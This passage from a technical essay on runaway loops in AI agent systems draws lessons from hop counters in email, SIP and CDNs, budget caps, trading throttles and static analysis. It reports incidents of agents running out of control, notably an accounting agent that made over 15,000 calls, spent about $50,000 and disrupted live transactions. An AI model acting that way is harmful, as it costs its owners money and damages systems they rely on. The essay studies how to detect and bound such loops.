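The detector also stops some loops that people build on purpose. One customer used two functions to download data that an outside service delivered one page at a time. The first function fetched a page and put a pointer to the next page in a queue, which triggered the second function. The second did the same to trigger the first, and they alternated until no pages were left. After AWS introduced the detector, downloads stopped at what the customer described as the 16th execution. If Lambda counts each function separately, as AWS's description suggests, the pair should have fetched about 32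 pages by then.

The two functions triggered each other in a circle, so the detector had correctly found recursion, though the customer objected that neither function wrote to the queue that triggered it. A count can't show whether each round fetches a new page, or whether the pages will run out. The customer also reported that an identical copy in another region ran far past 16 without interruption. The lineage record there showed the higher count, but Lambda didn't act on it.

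At the time, customers apparently had to ask AWS's support staff to turn the detector off. They can now do so themselves for each function, but the setting offers only "Allow" and "Terminate", so a customer who expects 200 pages can't raise the limit to 250. An adjustable limit would be safer, because with the detector off, a bug in the code that recognises the last page could keep the download running until someone notices the bill.

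### Counters in email, telephony and web traffic

Email has used the same idea for decades. Each mail server that handles a message adds a line beginning "Received", so any server can detect a loop by counting these lines. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the email standard, calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and says the limit should normally be at least 100 lines.

Some mail software uses a much lower limit. SparkPost's *mail loop*, a documentation page for one such program, gives a default of 20, which is low enough to reject genuine mail. On the mailing list for the Exim mail server, a user described a suspected loop that turned out to be a real message from IBM that had passed through 29 servers. In reply, Dukhovni (2023) suggested that it had gone through mailing lists and then a forwarding address, such as a university alumni address. A limit of 100 lets such messages through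 but allows each loop to waste up to 100 deliveries. Email is cheap enough to make this acceptable, but 100 wasted steps by an AI agent could cost far more.

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, counts down instead of up. Every request must carry a number called Max-Forwards, with a recommended starting value of 70. *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002) specifies that each server reduces this number by one and that the request gets an error if the number reaches zero before it arrives. Because the limit travels with the request, servers don't each have to choose their own.

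A third method is to record the name of each system that handles a message. Content delivery networks (CDNs) keep copies of websites on servers close to users and sometimes forward requests to one another. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) defines a field called CDN-Loop, to which each network adds its own name. If a network's name is already in the field when a request arrives, that network has handled the request before.

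| System | What travels with the message | When a program can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | One line per server | At each server's own limit, normally at least 100 |
| SIP | A number that falls by one per server | At zero, usually after 70 steps |
| CDN-Loop | The name of each network | When a network finds its own name |
| Lambda | A count of a function's runs | After about 16 runs |

A list of names can reveal a loop the first time a request returns, but not every returning request is in a loop. Suppose someone calls an office number, and the server forwards the call to a home number that the same server handles. The request returns to the server, but with a new destination. SIP's developers call this a *spiral*. A SIP server can attach to each request a hash of everything that determines where it forwards the request. If the request returns, the server computes the hash again and rejects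 the request as a loop only if the two hashes match.

This check works well for a server that follows fixed forwarding rules, because the same information leads to the same decision. It would be less reliable for agents, because an agent reviewing the same draft twice, for example, may reject it the first time and approve it the second.

### When one message becomes two

A hop limit restricts how long each path can be, but not how many paths there are. SIP servers can *fork* a call, which means sending it to several addresses at once, so that a desk phone and a mobile both ring. Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, describe what happens when two servers have two accounts each, and every account forwards its calls to both accounts on the other server. One request becomes two, then four,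 then eight. Each copy has its own Max-Forwards number, which falls from 70 to zero as it should, so no copy ever exceeds the limit. With b copies per step and L steps, the total number of requests is

1 + b + b² + … + bᴸ = (bᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

For two copies and 70 steps, the total is 2⁷¹ − 1, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, of which the last step accounts for 2⁷⁰.

Developers tried a version of this at a compatibility test, with more than two servers and a limit of 20. A few messages were enough to start the servers bombarding each other. Some servers crashed, rebooted and rejoined the exchange. After letting it run for several hours, the developers estimated that it would have taken just under ten days to finish. Sparks and colleagues say that a limit of 70 would have stretched this to three trillion years, but doubling ten days fifty times gives about 30 trillion.

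Lambda's lower limit reduces the danger of branching but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a faulty function puts two messages in its own queue each time it runs, and each message carries the count for its own path. The function would run 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 times before Lambda had stopped every branch. With three messages per run, it would run over 21 million times.

Checking for a loop the first time a request returns helps more. If both servers in the SIP example had done this, the call would have generated only 14 messages. But the check helps much less when many accounts forward to each other, because a request can visit all of them before it returns to any. With ten accounts that each forward to all ten, Sparks and colleagues calculate that a single call would generate 9,864,100 requests, even if every server checks for loops. Ten agents that each respond to a question by consulting the whole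 group could produce similar growth.

An additional remedy is a second number, *Max-Breadth*, which limits how many copies of a request can be active at once. It starts at 60, and a server that forks a request divides the number among the copies, so two copies might get 30 each. A copy with a value of 1 can still go to several addresses, but only one after another. Once a copy receives its final response, the server can reuse its share. Max-Breadth therefore spreads the traffic over time without reducing the total, which gives operators a better chance to notice and intervene.

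Sparks and colleagues considered a stricter version in which servers could not reuse a share. They rejected it because it would have limited how far ordinary calls could travel and probably broken existing systems. A strict budget seems better for agents, since few existing systems would depend on the looser rule. An agent that receives B steps would use one itself and divide at most B − 1 among the messages it sends. The total number of steps could not exceed the original budget, however the work branched, because no agent could create steps. For example, an orchestrator with 100 steps could use one and give 33 to each of three agents. This resembles the weights in Huang's method for detecting termination, except that each step uses up part of the budget.

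The budget is hard to divide well, since one agent may run out of steps while another has 20 to spare. Agents can safely return unused steps to the orchestrator, which can then give them to agents that need more.

### Replies that start again from zero

Counters also fail when a program answers a message instead of forwarding it. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow found servers that respond to an error message with another error message. An attacker can make two such servers answer each other forever by sending a single message. The researchers disclosed the problem in 2024 as "Loop DoS" (denial of service).

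Data packets on the internet carry a hop limit, which stops a packet that circulates between routers. But each error message is a new packet with its own hop limit, so these checks can't interrupt the exchange, as *Loop DoS*, from the German research centre CISPA, explains. The relay between Ash and Flux had the same structure, because each agent wrote a new message instead of forwarding the other's.

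Email has a partial solution. A server that can't deliver a message sends back a notice with an empty return address, and Klensin tells the developers of automatic mail programs not to reply to such notices. A notice that can't be delivered therefore doesn't produce another notice. Agents could mark simple confirmations the same way, which would stop two of them from thanking each other indefinitely. It wouldn't stop the argument over variable names, because the reviewer's complaints require an answer.

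In that case, the reply has to inherit the count from the message it answers. SIP's developers learned this from *back-to-back user agents*, devices that accept a call request on one side and create a new one on the other. Under the original rules, these devices could give the new request a fresh Max-Forwards value. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) reports that this had led to endless loops "numerous times" and caused service outages. Manufacturers had tried other methods of detecting the loops, such as putting an identifier in each request and counting how often it came back. Kaplan and Pascual considered these methods unreliable because nobody could say how many times was too many, and because other devices on the path could interfere. Their standard requires the device to copy the old number to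 the new request and reduce it by one.

An AI agent is much like one of these devices. It reads a message, decides what to do and writes a new message, often with none of the original wording. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) make this comparison in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* for an agent that relays a conversation between a user and a second agent.

### What has to travel with an agent's task

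The program that runs an agent should store the count outside the text that the model reads and writes. If the count is only a phrase such as "step 12 of 16" in the conversation, the model may leave it out of its next message, or the program may delete it when it shortens the history. The program should read the count from the incoming message and attach the new value to everything the agent sends as a result. The program also needs a job number to distinguish a long exchange about one task from short exchanges about many.

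If an agent handles several jobs in one conversation, the program may be unable to determine which job led to a particular message. It could use the highest count among the jobs, as Lambda does with batches, but then a loop in one job could stop the others. Giving each job its own conversation avoids this.

How agents should pass on the step count depends on whether the first agent stays involved after a handoff. Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish a *blind transfer*, in which the first agent passes the user to a second and drops out, from a *sidebar*, in which it consults the second agent privately and then continues. In a blind transfer, the first agent has to include the count in the information it hands over. In a sidebar, both the question and the answer have to include the count, or the first agent could ask repeatedly without the count rising.

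The count also has to be preserved when agents communicate through files or scheduled jobs. If the coder writes a request into a shared file and the reviewer finds it there, the reviewer's program has no message containing the count. The same happens when a Lambda loop passes through DynamoDB. The program that manages the files could store the job number and count with each file, and a scheduler could store them with each scheduled job. Similarly, if OpenClaw limited only the replies that it delivers between agents itself, a relay through Discord like that of Ash and Flux would not count towards the limit.

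A new request from a person should normally start a new count. This would have kept the count low in the conversation that the owner of Ash and Flux mistook for a loop.

A limit of 16 runs per agent would stop the argument over variable names at the coder's sixteenth draft, but it would also stop a productive review that needed a seventeenth. Every fixed limit has this weakness. But a hop counter adds only a few bytes to each message, and it needs no model calls and no view of the whole system.

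That makes it especially useful between companies. For example, the agents of a buyer, a supplier and a shipping company might question one another in a circle that no single company's log shows. If each company added its name to the request, as in CDN-Loop, the shipping company's question would reach the buyer with the buyer's own name on it. The buyer's program would immediately detect that its request had come back, without access to the other companies' logs.

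This works only if every company preserves the field, and some may remove it without meaning any harm. Sparks and colleagues warn that a call can lose its history when it passes from SIP into the ordinary telephone network and back. Kaplan and Pascual add that some operators reset the numbers to hide how many devices a request has passed through. An AI provider might also want to hide how many sub-agents it uses. It could do so and still let others detect the loop by passing on the incoming count plus one, however many steps the request took inside its own system. If a partner strips the count but returns the job number, the buyer's program can look up the last count it recorded. If both are gone, the program can only limit how many requests it accepts from that partner.

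### Current proposals for agent protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the SIP and email standards, is now considering protocols for AI agents. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, May 2026), a draft with no official standing, proposes what such protocols should include. It covers chains in which one agent delegates to another, which may delegate further. The identity of whoever authorised the task must be preserved at every step, and no agent may pass on more authority than it received. The draft also requires a way to cancel tasks, but it doesn't require a hop count, a limit on chain length or any form of loop detection.

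This gap is surprising, given how much trouble the same omission caused in SIP. The draft provides for a *mediator* that translates requests between agent protocols, such as Google's A2A and whatever the IETF develops, and a count is most likely to get lost there. Reddy and colleagues require an error message when a translation fails, but a translation that succeeds and drops the count would produce no error.

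The draft requires each agent to be able to verify that the chain of delegation leads back to the original authorisation, and this chain could serve as a partial counter. If every delegation adds a signed link, an agent could count the links and refuse a task that has been delegated too many times. This would not count replies, so if the coder delegated a review once and then argued with the reviewer for a week, the chain would still have only one link.

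## Escalation and spending limits: a price spiral and runaway agent bills

A hop counter limits how many steps a message can take, but not how large each step is. In an escalation, where each round is larger than the last, a few dozen rounds can do serious damage. In a well-documented case from 2011 that involved no AI agents, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers kept responding to each other until an out-of-print biology book cost more than $23 million.

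### A biology book for $23.7 million

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of the lab went to buy an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost $1.73 million and about $2.2 million. Eisen kept checking the page and worked out both sellers' rules from the prices:

1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
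2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule makes sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Together, the rules multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

The price therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, which is 10.78 times the $2.2 million that bordeebook was asking when Eisen's lab first looked. The number of rounds in between is

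ln 10.78 / ln 1.2684 ≈ 10.

The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If the spiral also began at about that price, it took 51 rounds to reach the peak, so the sellers had about six weeks to notice it before Eisen did.

An overseer who reviewed either program separately would have found nothing wrong. Profnath's rule, for instance, only undercuts a competitor. Prices escalate whenever the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1, which happens here if bordeebook adds more than 0.17% to profnath's price. Lowering the prices did not remove the cause. With the same two rules still running, the book would have passed $1 million again in 38 days.

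### Estimating the growth per round

No price ever recurs in this spiral, so a rule that looks for repeated prices would have missed it. The ratio between one day's price and the next does recur, and a detector can estimate it from any two readings:

g = (xₙ / x₀)^(1/n),

where x₀ is the first reading and xₙ is the reading n rounds later. For the book, g = 10.78^(1/10) ≈ 1.268. One odd reading at either end would distort this estimate. A sturdier method is to plot the logarithm of every reading against the round number and fit a straight line, whose slope is the logarithm of g.

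Starting from $134.97, an alarm set to go off when a price doubles within a week would have done so in the third round, at about $275. A fixed ceiling of $1,000 would have triggered an alarm in the ninth, at about $1,150. Either would have been good enough here, and Eisen remarks that the programs lacked any such sanity check. The growth rule has the advantage that nobody needs to know what the book is worth.

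For agents, the rule could track open tasks, messages per hour or spending per round. It should ignore growth until the count passes some minimum, because a small change in a low count is a large percentage change. Going from one message to three, for example, is a tripling. If messages arrive independently at an average of five an hour, the hourly count typically varies by about two (√5), or 45%. At 500 an hour, it varies by about 22, or 4.5%.

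Agents often don't act in daily rounds, so a detector has to compare fixed periods, and the length of the period matters. A value that grows steadily by 27% a day grows by only 1% an hour, so an hourly check with a 20% threshold would never flag it.

### Honest work that grows quickly

Useful work can grow faster than the book price did. Suppose an orchestrator splits a job into 4 parts, the agents that receive them split each part into 4 again, and the next agents do the same. The number of new tasks per round is 1, 4, 16 and 64, and then the agents stop splitting the work and carry out the 64 small tasks. For three rounds, this growth looks exactly like runaway delegation, and any growth threshold low enough to detect the book price spiral would raise a false alarm.

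Waiting a few more rounds would show whether this is a runaway loop, but it gets expensive. If the number of new tasks keeps quadrupling each round, the seventh round adds 4,096.

A better measure is the average number of new tasks that each task creates, m. If m stays below 1, one task leads on average to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

tasks, including itself. That is 10 tasks for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. If m stays at 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. In the honest job, m is 4 for three levels and then drops to zero. An overseer could ask the orchestrator in advance how many tasks to expect, which here is 85, and raise an alarm at twice that number.

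Wikipedia's Addbot would also have set off a growth alarm on its first day, although it was doing an approved job.

A growth rule also misses every loop that runs at a steady pace. The reviewer who suggests one more feature after each draft adds the same amount of work every time, so the bill keeps rising while its percentage growth shrinks each round. Catching this kind of loop requires a limit on total spending.

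### A rule for trading algorithms

Financial regulators already require several kinds of limits. In the EU, Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check every order before sending it. Firms must block orders whose price falls outside set limits, and cap the value and size of orders and the number of messages they send.

The third paragraph adds a throttle on repetition, requiring firms to count how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". The article doesn't specify that number or when the count returns to zero.

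The requirement was still in force in February 2026, when the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a non-binding briefing on these controls. ESMA classes the throttle as a *hard block*. Each firm sets its own limit, but traders must not be able to override it themselves, and any change should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. ESMA also strongly recommends *soft blocks*, warnings at a lower threshold that a trader has to dismiss actively. A firm may leave out the throttle if its strategies have no pre-set repetition or if other controls already serve the same purpose, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment.

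The rule doesn't apply to booksellers, but their case shows what each control would do. A throttle set at 20 repricings would have stopped the spiral at about $15,700. But it would also have stopped a healthy program that changed its price by a cent a day, and it would never have triggered if the count had reset every morning. The price limits would have worked better. Article 15 requires them both for single orders and over a period of time, and the spiral shows why the second kind is needed. A limit of 30% per change would have allowed every one of bordeebook's daily increases, while a weekly limit would have caught a price that rose more than fivefold in seven days.

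For agents, the throttle seems most useful for scheduled jobs. Flux's open-ended job for checking messages, for example, could have run 100 times and then waited for the owner to renew it. But the owner might renew it out of habit. ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit is triggered and to use those figures when they revise it, which would at least reveal a limit that people always renew without thinking.

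### A catalogue of budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, June 2026) collects reports of AI agents that spent more than their users intended. Khan selected 21 agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a setting for budgets or token limits or had an issue whose title reported a cost overrun. Khan then searched the projects' issues for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop".

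The catalogue has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for budget features, and 5 as borderline. The eight categories cover all 110 entries, not just the incidents.

| Category | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users can't see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Context that keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
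| Stored data that keeps growing | 13 | 5 |
| No overall budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa 0.44). Khan emphasises a much higher figure of 0.84, but that measures agreement on a different set of labels, which separates fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Under those labels, 82 entries count as bugs. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping that Khan calls editorial, so the 0.84 figure does not confirm it.

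The catalogue shows that the problem recurs across independent projects, which is all Khan claims. It can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having them. As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without that criterion and found likely cases in 12. One person classified all of these, and a project with thousands of users counts even if only one of them had an overrun.

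Developers fixed several of the bugs in Khan's catalogue within two days of a report, so the weak point was noticing the problem. Khan also observes that no overrun in the catalogue was prevented before a user paid for it, but that is true almost by definition, since people rarely report an overrun that didn't happen.

Most of the losses are modest, but the largest, about $2,150, dominates the total. A loop that began when Claude Code shortened its history cost one user $235 in four days. The most awkward entry for an overseer is a monitoring component that used a language model to observe an agent's work and sent the model up to 2 million tokens in a single call. At $10 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $20.

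### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security business Mandiant, describes how companies moved over the past year from AI tools that advise people to agents that carry out whole operations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, September 2026) draws on research by Google and Mandiant to report what can go wrong.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case of a financial company whose agent reconciled anomalies in its accounts and had permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another. Without any attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted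 live transactions before anyone stopped it.

The agent must have made over four calls a second, costing about $3.30 each on average. An agent that waits for one model reply before requesting the next could hardly work that fast, so it probably made many calls in parallel. This is consistent with Churchill's description of each attempt as a burst of paid calls.

The detectors described so far might not have caught it. A growth rule might have fired in the first minute, but not later if the agent kept up a steady rate. A rule that counts identical failures, like the one in OpenHands, would have stopped the agent after three identical attempts, but an agent trying different corrections is unlikely to make them. A spending cap would have worked in either case, because it depends only on how much the agent spends, whatever it is trying to do.

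The agent spent $50,000 an hour, or about $830 a minute, so a prompt alert would have saved most of the money if someone had responded within ten minutes. Churchill argues that a spending alert would have been useless because the run would have been over by the time it fired, but that is true only of a slow alert, such as one based on the next morning's bill. Churchill is right that an automatic stop is better, and also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when a tool fails in a way it can't resolve, which would have prevented this loop.

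A spending cap would not have protected the transactions. With a limit of $1,000, the agent could still have made about 300 calls, and with permission to change the billing data, it might have done its damage in the first ten. To prevent such damage, Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

### What to count, and when

A spending limit has to track actual cost. Many frameworks limit only the number of turns or steps, and users treat this as a limit on cost. Khan tested three such limits with a budget of $0.0054, and in the worst case spending reached 1,395% of it. This happened because a call that reads 200,000 tokens costs far more than one that reads 2,000, but both count as one step.

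Two other tools in the test tracked spending but checked the total only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. A single call can exceed a half-cent budget several times over. With a $50 budget, one extra call would rarely matter, unless an agent had dozens of calls running at once.

Before each call, Khan's own program estimates the most the call could cost and sets that amount aside, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. Afterward, it returns any unspent money to the budget. In Khan's tests, this never overspent. But the estimates have to be high, averaging about six times the actual cost by default, so the program may refuse a call that the budget could have covered. The estimates also fail for models that reason before they answer, because providers charge for the hidden reasoning and the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it.

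Agents that share a budget can also overspend it by checking the balance at the same time. Suppose $3 is left, and five agents are each about to make a call that costs $2. If all five check the balance before any of them pays, every check passes, and together they spend $10. Khan reproduced this kind of error on purpose, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the program checked the balance and deducted the cost in one uninterrupted step, they overspent in none. This fix takes only a few lines of ordinary code. Khan's more elaborate version makes the faulty code impossible to compile, which protects against programmers who forget to combine the two steps.

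### Warning at 85%, stopping at 100%

Stopping an agent abruptly can waste all its work. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 11 coding agents at once through a single account. Three of them failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, and their work was lost because an agent usually can't resume where it left off.

HiveMind, the system they built in response, sits between the agents and the model provider, so the agents' own code doesn't have to change. It gives each agent a token limit out of a common pool and adds up what the agent uses:

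1. At 85% of the limit, the agent gets a warning.
2. At 100%, HiveMind saves the agent's state to disk and stops it.

With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the warning comes at 170,000. The agent then has 30,000 tokens to finish, or at least to write down what remains. If someone later decides the work is worth continuing, the agent can resume from its saved state. Restoring that state can't undo an email the agent has sent, and if the agent was in a loop, it may well resume the loop.

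The faster an agent spends, the less time the warning gives a person to act. At the ledger agent's rate, a budget of $1,000 would last 72 seconds, with 11 seconds between the warning and the stop. At the rate of the Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days, a budget of $100 would leave about six hours between the warning and the stop. A warning is therefore useful against slow loops, but fast loops need the automatic stop.

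Agyemang and colleagues provide little evidence on whether the two stages work. Their main tests used a simulated model provider and measured how many agents survive when they compete for limited capacity. Automatic retrying after errors helped most in those tests. Retry loops are the largest category in Khan's catalogue, but HiveMind, unlike the ledger agent, limits its retries.

### Limits that add up to no limit

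A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit the group's total spending. If every agent may spend $50 and create ten others with the same permissions, an orchestrator, its 10 agents, their 100 and the next 1,000 can together spend $55,550 without any agent exceeding its limit. That is more than the ledger agent spent, and another level of agents would bring the total to over half a million dollars.

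ESMA warns against the same mistake in trading, where firms often split a large order into many small ones. It considers checking only the small orders insufficient. Firms must also check the running total against the original order, which ESMA says is meant to catch possible loops in the program that does the splitting.

The remedy for agents is to take each new agent's budget out of its parent's, like the step budget suggested earlier for branching messages. Khan's program does this with money. A shared pool without individual limits would also cap total spending, but one looping agent could use up the money for all the others.

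A per-run limit can fail in the same way when a job repeats. A scheduled job limited to $50 per run can spend $1,200 a day if it runs hourly, so it needs a daily limit as well. When a group's budget runs out, stopping the orchestrator alone is not enough, for the same reasons that recursive shutdown is necessary.

### How high to set the limit

A cap is attractive because it requires no judgement about the agent's work. A program adds up the cost and compares it with the limit, without any model calls. As long as the accounting is accurate, the owner knows the worst-case cost in advance. The cap also catches every loop that spends enough to reach it, whatever the cause.

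A spending cap acts late. Agyemang and colleagues say a single coding session may use between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens. A cap high enough for the longest sessions lets a job that should have taken 50,000 tokens waste another 450,000 before it stops. Separate caps for different kinds of job reduce this waste, if someone can predict how many tokens each kind needs.

A lower spending cap interrupts more healthy runs. If one run in 1,000 is a loop, as in the earlier example, a cap that stops every loop and 1% of healthy runs would stop about 10 healthy runs for each loop. Raising the cap until it stops only 0.1% of healthy runs would reduce that to about one, but each loop would cost more before it was stopped.

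The healthy runs that reach a spending cap are by definition the longest and most expensive ones, and some will be at a bad point to stop. A coding agent stopped partway through reorganising a program, with 12 tests passing instead of 40, would leave the program worse than before. Saving the agent's state helps only if someone looks at it soon.

That person can't tell from "budget reached" alone whether the cause was a retry loop, an oversized image or a difficult task that was nearly finished, and more money is the right response only to the last. The record should therefore include what the agent spent in each round and what it produced. ESMA's rule for traders makes sense here too. Whoever wants the work to continue, including the agent, shouldn't be able to raise the limit alone.

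## Finding unbounded loops before the code runs: IAL-Scan

A limit on turns or spending stops only the loops it applies to, and a developer can easily leave one out or put it in the wrong place. *Static analysis*, which examines source code without running it, can find such mistakes before a loop costs anything. Because of the halting problem, it can't determine for every loop whether the loop will end, but it can often do something easier and check whether the code contains a limit that would force the loop to end.

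### Looking for a way out

The simplest check treats a group of agents as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that may follow it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that extracts this graph from code written in four agent frameworks. The software searches forwards from the start to find every step the agents can reach, then backwards from the exits to find every step from which they can finish. A step they can reach but can't finish from is a trap. In one of the 18 test workflows, brainstorming agents took turns in a circle with no arrow to the exit. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the test doesn't measure how common such traps are.

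The coder and the reviewer would pass this check because an arrow leads from the reviewer to the merge, and the check doesn't test whether the reviewer will ever approve. To catch their argument, an analyser has to determine whether anything limits how many times the reviewer can send a draft back.

### How IAL-Scan works

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built IAL-Scan to answer that question. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", their term for a runaway loop of model calls, tool calls or agent runs. The analysis has six steps:

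1. IAL-Scan reads the project's Python code and records its loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits. It has rules for eight frameworks, because each expresses these things differently. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by connecting two steps in both directions, without writing a loop command.
2. It connects these elements in a graph, whose arrows stand for calls, handoffs between agents and other ways in which one element leads to another.
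3. It finds the graph's strongly connected components, which show where repetition is possible.
4. It discards components that no agent can reach, that involve no costly calls or growing data, or that match a harmless type, such as reading a long list page by page.
5. For each remaining component, it works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers it.
6. A language model, by default GPT-5.5, reads an extract of the code for ambiguous candidates and can remove them, for example because they are test code. It can't add any.

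A *strongly connected component* is a set of nodes that can all reach one another, and to which no other node can be added while keeping this true. Suppose an orchestrator starts the coder, the coder and the reviewer exchange drafts, and approved drafts go to a merge step. The coder and the reviewer form a component. The orchestrator and the merge step don't belong to it, because no path leads back to the orchestrator or back from the merge step. A single node counts as a loop only if it has an arrow to itself, like a function that calls itself. Unlike the knots used to detect deadlock, a component may have arrows leading out of it, so the agents may be able to leave the loop.

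### A web search with no limit

The paper's main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. One of its functions sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot, which can ask for a web search. The function works roughly like this:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, it adds the model's message and a tool message to the conversation.
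3. If the reply's "finish reason" is "tool_calls", it returns to step 1. Otherwise, it returns the reply.

The model call and the growing conversation are part of the same component. The loop exits only when the model returns no tool calls. Because this exit depends entirely on the model's output, and the function has no maximum number of searches or time limit, IAL-Scan records an exit but no bound.

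This loop would probably stop by accident, when the conversation became too long for the model. Suppose the conversation starts at 2,000 tokens, each round adds 1,000, and the model accepts at most 200,000. The 200th call would exceed that limit and presumably fail. By then, the model would have read about 20 million tokens for one question, which costs about $200 at $10 per million.

Another branch of the code lacks even this accidental limit. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the function adds nothing to the conversation and calls the model again with the same input. The model may answer differently next time, but nothing in the function guarantees it.

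### A limit in the wrong place

A limit covers a loop if every round uses up part of the limit and nothing in the loop restores it. Many limits fail this test even though they appear right next to the loop.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, developers can limit the number of turns with max_turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that this limit applies to a single run, which ends with an error if it goes over. Suppose a program runs the coder with a limit of 10 turns, runs the reviewer with the same limit, and repeats both until the reviewer approves. No run takes more than 10 turns, but 100 rounds can take 2,000, and nothing limits the number of rounds. Developers can also replace the error with a prepared answer, such as an apology for not finishing. The program might then send the apology to the reviewer as if it were a draft.

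AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, has the same weakness. According to Microsoft, the conditions that end a conversation reset automatically after each run. In one example, a primary agent and a critic stop after three messages and can then resume where they left off. This is convenient if a person decides whether they should continue, but if a program always restarts them, the three-message limit doesn't cap the total number of messages.

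LangGraph's recursion_limit caps the number of steps in the whole graph. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example of a loop it catches, in which step a leads to b and b leads back to a. The resulting error prevents only infinite loops that follow the graph's arrows, though LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says it "prevents infinite loops". Hou and colleagues found a loop inside a single step of a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model's reply is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. LangGraph can't count another step until this one ends, so the limit never takes effect.

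Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, show how limits on nested loops can add up to a known maximum. In their system, a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempts of that step and everything after it. If step v may make mᵥ attempts per round, and the whole group may send work back at most R times, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ.

With 10 attempts for the coder, 5 for the reviewer and R = 2, the maximum is 45, which the owner can calculate before starting. R has to be a single count for the whole group. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step had its own count, two steps could send work back to each other forever. That can happen only if sending work back also restores those counts, since otherwise both would eventually run out.

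### From 340 candidates to 68 failures

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, totalling 33 million lines of Python. The first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had a limit in a form that IAL-Scan did not detect, such as a counter outside the loop.

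The model's filtering therefore raised precision, the share of reports that are correct, from 20% (68 of 340) to 91.9% (68 of 74). The 20% may be too low because the researchers describe checking the 74 remaining reports but not the 266 candidates the model removed. Any real failures among those 266 are counted as false alarms.

The filter's results also vary between runs, which the 91.9% doesn't reflect. Two more runs on the same 340 candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 failures. The first produced 73 reports, nine of which were not on the list of 68. The original run had only six such reports, so at least three of the nine were new, and they may have been real failures that the original run missed. With other models as the filter, IAL-Scan kept between 41 and 54 of the 68. But the list came from a run with GPT-5.5, so no other model could have scored higher than it did.

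| Type of loop | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that trigger the same process again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retry loops are the most common type, but conversations without a turn limit affect the most projects. *Ending a chat*, from the AutoGen offshoot AG2, lists seven ways to end a conversation. Only two of them, a maximum number of rounds and a maximum number of automatic replies, set a limit in advance. A developer may instead rely on an agreed word, as in Microsoft's example, where the critic writes "APPROVE" when the other agent has addressed its feedback. The conversation can then continue indefinitely if the critic always finds something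 else to improve. Adding a maximum number of rounds usually takes one line of code.

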